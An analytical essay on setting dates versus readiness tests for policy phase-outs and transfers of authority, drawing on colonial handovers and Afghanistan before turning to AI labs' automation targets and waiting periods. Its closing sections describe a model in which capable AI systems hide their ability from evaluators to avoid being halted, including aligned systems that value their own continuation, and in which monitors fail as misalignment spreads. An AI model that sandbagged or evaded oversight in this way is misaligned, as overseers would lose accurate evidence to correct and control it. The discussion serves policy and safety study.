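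A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The American ban on many semi-automatic rifles, passed in 1994, expired after ten years because its supporters couldn't get a majority to renew it. The tax cuts of 2001 also had an end date, but Congress extended them and then made most of them permanent. An expiry date is therefore most likely to end a law when the people it burdens are better organised than those it protects, as is likely with limits on AI companies.

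Lawmakers can reverse that advantage by putting an expiry date on the permission instead of the limit. A licence to deploy a model for a dangerous use could last a year, after which the developer would have to show again that its safeguards work. Renewal can also be automatic. The amended AI Act gives the Commission certain powers to change technical details for five years at a time, and these renew unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

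The default outcome when no one makes a decision matters most when the evidence is unclear. Under the Montreal Protocol, the phase-out of CFCs applied to inhalers unless a country proved that it had no alternative. California's board had to decide whether batteries would be ready, and because it had doubts, it gave relief to every carmaker, whether or not it had tried to comply. Requiring each company to apply separately and show what it had done to prepare would have protected the ones that made an effort.

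A scheduled review works best if it comes well before the deadline and can change only certain things. Dekarbo update reports that the member states' position on an EU methane rule would give importers of oil, gas and coal an extra year, until January 2028, and allow at most two further one-year delays after reviews in 2027 and 2028. Importers would know from the start how long the delay could be, but also that the date could move. The parliament wants to grant all three years at once.

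Some agreements allow changes in one direction only. The Paris Agreement on climate change lets a country revise its target at any time to make it more ambitious. That rule can't prevent a country from missing its target or from leaving the agreement, as the United States has done twice. It may also lead countries to set cautious targets at first, since they can't openly weaken one that turns out to be too strict. A legislature can't bind its successors this way, because the next majority can repeal both the restriction and the date.

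The EU's new AI Office has a more flexible tool for individual companies. If a company under investigation offers a commitment, the office can make it legally binding, with penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of a breach. The office can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks the commitment, or if it gave misleading information. A developer's promise about a deployment date could become legally binding this way, but only within an investigation under the Act.

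### What the kept timetables had

The table compares the cases on the two features that seem most likely to matter.

| Timetable | Substitute when the date was set | Who could change the date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | In development | Treaty members, without ratification | Tightened and largely kept |
| British coal | On sale | Ministers | Moved forward and kept |
| California's electric cars | Prototype with weak batteries | An appointed board | Dropped before the first step |
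| German nuclear power | On sale, with more pollution | Parliament | Extended, restored, kept a few months late |
| EU cars | On sale, with a minority of buyers | EU legislature | In force, likely to weaken |
| EU high-risk AI | Standards not written | EU legislature | Postponed 12 to 16 months |
| Colorado AI | Rules not written | State legislature | Postponed, then replaced |

The timetables that were kept did not always have a firmer legal form or longer notice than the others. Britain's minister could have withdrawn the coal date with a speech, while Germany wrote its date into a statute and changed it three times. The EU gave carmakers 12 years' notice, more than Britain gave its coal stations.

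Whether a workable substitute existed explains more of these outcomes. It fits the contrasts between CFCs and methyl bromide and between British coal and California's cars. The AI laws lacked the equivalent of a substitute, a known way to comply. But European carmakers had electric models to sell and still pressed for a weaker rule, because many of them earned more from combustion cars and faced Chinese competition in electric ones. Chemical companies, by contrast, expected to profit from replacing CFCs. Whether the affected companies can make money after the date may therefore matter as much as whether the technology exists.

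Early steps may also have helped. CFC producers had to cut output within a few years, so members could see whether the timetable was working long before the final date. California's first step was eight years away, and the board abandoned it before learning how many electric cars people would buy. With so few cases, though, these explanations fit about equally well.

Governments also choose their dates with some idea of what they can achieve. *Prospects for Powering Past Coal* (Jewell et al., 2019) studied the countries that had joined an alliance to phase out coal power. These countries tended to be rich, to use little coal and to have power stations that were already near the end of their lives. These conditions may have made their promises easy both to make and to keep, so their record is a poor guide to what a date would achieve in a country that is still building coal plants.

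## Setting a date to hand over authority

In a handover, unlike a phase-out, the substitute is a successor whose readiness depends partly on what it expects to happen. Once a government announces a date for giving up authority, its officials have to plan to leave, and its successor knows when it will need trained staff, a budget and perhaps an army. But the successor may still not be ready when the date arrives.

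A readiness test avoids that problem, but the current holder of the authority usually judges the result. The holder may like having the authority and can always find one more thing for the receiver to improve.

Such a test can itself keep the receiver from becoming ready. Suppose the receiver will prepare only if it expects to gain more than 3 by doing so, and taking over is worth 10 to it if it has prepared and 2 if it hasn't. With a fixed date, preparing raises the value of taking over by 8, so the receiver prepares. With a test, an unprepared receiver gets nothing, and a prepared one gets 10 only if the holder lets it pass. If the receiver thinks the chance of that is below 30 per cent, it expects to gain less than 3, so it doesn't prepare, and the holder can truthfully report that it isn't ready.

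### The Philippines

The United States tried both a condition and a date in the Philippines. The Jones Act of 1916 promised independence as soon as the islands had a stable government. In December 1920 President Woodrow Wilson told Congress that they had met this condition, but Congress did not act. The next administration sent its own mission, which concluded in 1921 that it was too early to leave. The law had set no standard for stability and appointed no one to judge it, so each side in Washington could apply its own standard.

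In 1934 the Tydings–McDuffie Act replaced the condition with a ten-year transition. Filipinos would write a constitution and elect a government to run most domestic affairs, while the United States kept control of foreign policy. That government took office in November 1935, so independence was due on 4 July 1946. Many American supporters of the law wanted to be rid of the islands. Farm groups wanted tariffs on Philippine sugar and coconut oil, and unions wanted to keep out Filipino workers.

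The Philippine government prepared for the date by hiring the American general Douglas MacArthur to help build a citizen army, which was supposed to reach full strength in 1946. Japan invaded in December 1941, when the army was far from ready, and occupied the country until 1945.

By then much of Manila was in ruins, and Washington could easily have justified a delay under the 1916 condition, but it kept the date. In 1944 Congress had even authorised the president to grant independence early.

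Setting a date for Philippine independence left the terms of the country's later relationship with the United States open. In 1946 Congress withheld war damage payments of more than $500 until the Philippines accepted a trade agreement. The agreement required the Philippines to amend its constitution to give Americans the same rights as Filipinos to exploit the country's natural resources. In 1947 the United States also obtained military bases there for 99 years. The Philippines had to negotiate these terms when it badly needed money.

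### British India

For years Britain had made self-government in India depend on agreement among Indians, above all between the Congress party and the Muslim League. In February 1947 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, announced that Britain would transfer power by June 1948 whether or not they had agreed. He hoped the date would force them to settle.

Attlee also said that Britain might hand power in some areas to the existing provincial governments if there was no agreement. This made control of a province much more valuable. The leader of Punjab's governing coalition resigned ten days later, and large-scale killings began there in March.

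In early June Louis Mountbatten, the last viceroy, announced a plan to divide the country and brought the date forward to 15 August 1947. Officials had about ten weeks to divide the army, the civil service and the treasury. Cyril Radcliffe, a British lawyer who had never been to India, had about five weeks to draw the borders through Punjab and Bengal. Britain published the borders on 17 August, two days after independence. Around 14 million people had to leave their homes, and estimates of the dead range from 200,000 to 2 million.

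Historians still disagree about how many people a later date would have saved. Mountbatten's defenders argue that Britain was losing the ability to govern, and thousands had died in Calcutta in August 1946, before anyone had set a date. More time might have let officials announce the borders and move troops to them before the handover, but it would also have given militias more time to arm. Either way, when Attlee set his deadline, nobody knew how many states would take over or where their borders would lie, so none of them could fully prepare.

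### Afghanistan

In November 2010 NATO and the Afghan government agreed that Afghan forces would take responsibility for security throughout the country by the end of 2014. They combined this date with a readiness test. Beginning in July 2011, officials transferred districts and provinces in five groups, after judging the strength of the Afghan forces, the quality of local government and the safety of daily life. Foreign troops often stayed in a district for some time after Afghan forces took responsibility for it.

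Fetzer, Souza, Vanden Eynde and Wright (2021), in *Security Transitions*, separately measured the effects of the transfer and of the troops' departure. They combined the timing of the transition with declassified military records of the conflict and a quarterly survey of residents about local security. Because districts changed over at different times, the researchers could compare those that had already done so with those that had not.

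A simple comparison might mislead, because officials may have started with places that were becoming calmer anyway. Fetzer and colleagues therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects the timing of a change but should not otherwise affect the outcome.

"Security Transitions" estimates that insurgent violence fell significantly soon after responsibility passed to Afghan forces, then rose when foreign troops physically left. If the Afghan forces had been strong enough to keep the peace alone, violence should have stayed low.

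Fetzer and colleagues conclude that the insurgents probably held back so that a district would look safe enough for foreign troops to leave, and then attacked a weaker opponent. For example, if a year without foreign troops is worth 20 to the insurgents, and attacking during the transfer raises the chance that the troops stay another year by 50 percentage points, then attacking loses the insurgents 10 on average. If the attacks would gain them only 6, they do better by waiting.

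Other explanations may account for part of the pattern. Afghan units may have patrolled less than foreign ones and so met fewer ambushes, and they may have lost air support when the foreign troops left. Fewer soldiers also remained to record attacks, but that would make the later rise look smaller than it was.

Officials judged the Afghan forces' readiness partly by the level of violence, so the insurgents' restraint could mislead them. A calm district qualified for transfer, and continued calm afterwards suggested that the Afghan forces could cope. But the calm showed only how the insurgents behaved while foreign troops were still there and might decide to stay.

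The ratings of Afghan units had a similar weakness. In 2011 American commanders changed the highest rating from "independent" to "independent with advisors", which could not show how a unit would fight without foreign help. The US Government Accountability Office reported the next year that this change partly explained why more units had reached the top level.

The final withdrawal also had a date: in February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to leave by 1 May 2021. The Taliban then largely stopped attacking American troops but went on attacking Afghan ones. President Joe Biden moved the date to September and then to the end of August. As the Americans left, the Afghan forces lost most of their air support and the contractors who maintained their aircraft. Kabul fell on 15 August, before the last American troops had left.

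### OpenAI's dates for automated research

AI developers have begun to set dates for giving research work to AI systems. In October 2025, Sam Altman set September 2026 as OpenAI's target for an AI assistant that does research at the level of an intern, and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first target, an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged whether it had succeeded.

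Much of the published evidence concerns how heavily researchers use AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at customer prices. The research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek points out that this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

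OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. An AI system classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

That figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, since OpenAI's definition includes human direction. But like the Afghan rating that assumed foreign advisers, the figure cannot show what the system would do alone. The tasks were also shorter than the few days in the definition.

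People have so far handed work to AI but kept authority over it. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. According to Business Standard, Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but thinks more autonomy on particular tasks could be useful, for example in drug discovery and software development.

It will be harder to judge whether OpenAI has met the second target. The company describes the automated researcher as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, but gives no task length or success rate. Without such criteria, OpenAI could declare success on the target date or explain away a failure.

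OpenAI has set a target date for the researcher but none for the safeguards it would need. The company admits it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and says it will slow or stop if it finds the risk unacceptable. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when OpenAI announced it had met its first target, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

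### Waiting periods

Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period together with the delay of its next training run. The wait postpones the handover in which a new frontier model begins to help build its successors. Amodei wants to let AI assist human researchers but prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without people. According to The Straits Times, he argues that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on the next generation at once. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait also gives researchers time to study the new model.

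The law that Amodei proposes would require a longer wait and let someone outside the company extend it:

| | Anthropic's experiment | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days after training | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Models covered | Those that advance the frontier | Those that are much more capable |
| Forbidden use | Research to make future models more capable | Work to advance the next frontier models |
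| Exempt | Alignment, security and safety work | Safety work |
| Who can lengthen the wait | Anthropic | A qualified public agency |

The AI Futures Project's proposed lag, which might last nine months, works in much the same way.

The exemption has a good purpose, because a new model may be the best tool for finding its own flaws or securing the company's computers. Banning all use of it could make the wait less valuable. Mynavi News adds that Anthropic will use a model for such work only after confirming that it is safe to use internally.

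Safety research and capability research overlap. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it better at programming. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety research, although Amodei suggests in his essay that an evaluator could decide.

Anthropic's rule works like a handover by date, because the restriction ends after 14 days whatever the researchers have found, unless the company extends it. Under the proposed law, an agency could extend the wait if the evidence was poor, and it would then need a readiness test. Business Standard notes that there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor.

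During a waiting period, researchers would probably move to older models, which is why Gould and Bostock expect it to delay progress so little. OpenAI saw a similar shift in August after it restricted work on its Astra model. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the share of computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week, and other models took up about 85 per cent of what Astra had lost.

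### Critics of the wait

Many critics think that the proposed waits are much too short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is not enough and the driver has to stop. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, but less if research continued with older models.

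Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that Amodei's proposals would still let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would continue as before but with official approval. Their objection applies most to an agency's decision about whether to extend the wait, since a minimum wait takes effect even if the agency learns nothing.

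Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will support them in Congress, because the one federal bill it has promoted did little of what the essay describes. He suggests writing a strong bill and seeing whether the company backs it. Tech Trenches worries instead that testing, evaluators and long waits would be harder on a company trying to reach the frontier than on one as rich as Anthropic.

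Others reject any date for the handover. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Under a permanent ban, regulators would not have to test whether superintelligence is ready for authority, but they would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent. Because a federal law would end the pause, developers would have a strong reason to get one passed quickly, even if it was weak.

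Amodei opposes a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain why he thinks developers can build it safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong. thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined. Without an answer, readers cannot tell whether Amodei mainly objects to pausing alone or to any pause.

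### How far the comparison goes

The Afghan case offers two warnings for AI. First, a calm period before a handover may be poor evidence of what follows, because the handover changes what each party can gain. A model may work well while engineers check its output because training has made it reliable, or because it has learned to avoid only the errors that engineers would catch. Second, a test should remove the help that will be withdrawn after the handover. For example, before relying on automated researchers without supervision, a company could measure how often they succeed without intervention in a setting where failure does little harm.

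With AI, however, those who hold authority are usually biased towards handing it over too early. Filipinos and Indians needed a deadline for the transfer because many American and British officials wanted to keep their colonies. An AI developer generally profits by giving a model more work sooner, so the public needs an earliest date, which a waiting period provides. A developer that runs its own readiness test is more likely to pass a model too soon than to hold it back indefinitely. Endless delay is a greater risk where the people who now hold authority would lose their jobs or influence by handing it over, as some officials and professionals might.

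The moral claims differ too. Colonised people had a right to govern themselves whatever a foreign government thought of their readiness, so every year of delay wronged them. Delaying a handover to an AI system may deprive people of useful work the system could do, but few people believe the system has a right to do that work.

The Philippine government prepared itself for a handover, whereas an AI system's developer prepares the system and also replaces it every few months. Evidence that one model is reliable is therefore partly out of date when the next model takes over the task.

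A developer can take work back from a model, whereas Britain could not take back India. But this gets harder once people stop maintaining the skills and staff to do it themselves. OpenAI reports that several of its teams held office hours to help researchers with technical problems. Attendance has fallen in 2026 as agents have become good at such problems, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. That team could easily restart them, but rebuilding a whole research staff would be much harder.

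### Settling the terms early

The Philippines had its date in law but had to accept poor trade terms once it was weak. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a reason for people to settle their terms with AI before they lose their bargaining power. Some people hope that humans and AI will stay in mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, because each will need the other. Mohseni argues from a mathematical model, without data, that this hope fails as AI becomes more capable unless the AI is aligned, here meaning that it gives weight to people's welfare.

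In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People have two kinds of leverage over an AI that gives their welfare no weight. It may need their labour and infrastructure, and they may be able to impose costs on it if bargaining fails. People can remain better off than before AI only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ

where x is the share of resources they need to be as well off as before. θ is the AI's productivity without people, as a fraction of its full productivity, so 1 − θ measures how much it depends on them. γ is the cost that people can impose, as a fraction of what the AI could produce.

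Suppose people need 20 per cent of resources and can do 15 per cent damage (γ = 0.15). If the AI can produce half its output without them, their leverage is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, well above the 0.2 they need. If it can produce 90 per cent without them, their leverage falls to 0.25, which is still just enough. But if the AI also becomes ten times as productive while the amount of damage people can do stays the same, γ falls to 0.015 and their leverage to 0.115, which is below 0.2.

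People may stop AI development if they expect more capable AI to leave them worse off, even if a better outcome exists. Suppose the present arrangement is worth 6 to people and 4 to the AI. More capable AI would raise the total to 20 but would be strong enough to leave people with 3, so people stop development. Both sides would prefer to continue if people could be sure of getting 8, which would leave 12 for the AI. The AI cannot credibly promise this on its own, because once it is stronger it will have no need to keep the promise. Patell and Guest describe the same difficulty for a country that expects to dominate others.

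Mohseni therefore recommends that, while people can still halt the transition, they build mechanisms that commit AI to future terms. Terms negotiated later would reflect the AI's greater power. In a scenario such as *AI 2040*, people would have to set the terms before development restarts.

It is unclear what such a device would look like. Mohseni acknowledges that it would have to bind a system that might eventually outthink the people or machines enforcing it. Controlling the supply of chips might preserve some leverage, but whoever controlled the chips might not use that leverage for everyone else's benefit.

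Monitors could also become less effective after the handover. Suppose aligned AI systems leave people 20 per cent of resources, while misaligned ones keep everything and use it to spread. If monitors catch 80 per cent of the misaligned systems and take away half their resources, the expected penalty is 40 per cent, which outweighs the 20 per cent gained by keeping everything, so misaligned systems die out. But if the monitors come from the population they watch, they become less reliable as misalignment spreads, and once more than half the systems are misaligned, misalignment spreads to the rest. Mohseni therefore wants monitors from outside that population.

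These results depend on disputed assumptions. People may keep finding new work that AI needs them to do, and so keep some leverage. Mohseni also accepts that people would lose nothing if bargaining failed, provided the AI could get what it wants without taking anything they have. An AI with limited goals would need much less alignment than one that can always use more resources.

### Reasons to hide ability

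The model also shows that halting AI at a capability threshold can give a highly capable AI a reason to hide its ability. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If continued development is worth V to the AI, and evaluators detect hidden ability with probability η, hiding is worth (1 − η)V on average. The AI does better by hiding whenever it gives up less than that to hide. If V is 10 and evaluators catch 30 per cent of cases, the AI benefits from hiding as long as it gives up less than 7. If it gives up only 1, evaluators must catch more than 90 per cent of cases to remove the incentive.

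Mohseni shows that, if highly capable systems are not too common, all of them hide their ability, including aligned ones that value their own continuation. Evaluators then cannot infer a system's ability from a low score, or its aims from the discovery that it hid its ability. Insurgents similarly distorted the evidence in Afghanistan's quiet districts, but the Afghan forces were the ones supposed to take over, whereas here the evidence is distorted by the same system that might receive more authority.

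The result assumes that the AI understands what will happen after the test and acts consistently to avoid it. Researchers have made language models deliberately underperform on capability tests. This shows that models can underperform deliberately, but not that they would do so unprompted to avoid a halt.

Mohseni recommends against basing a decision to halt AI on capability alone. The same reasoning applies to waiting periods. Anthropic's waiting period covers only models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's proposed law covers only those that are much more capable, so a model that hid its ability might be exempt from both. Under annawang's proposal, developers would have to wait before using any checkpoint internally, so a model could not be put to use sooner by scoring low on tests. However, developers would also have to wait for many models that pose no danger.
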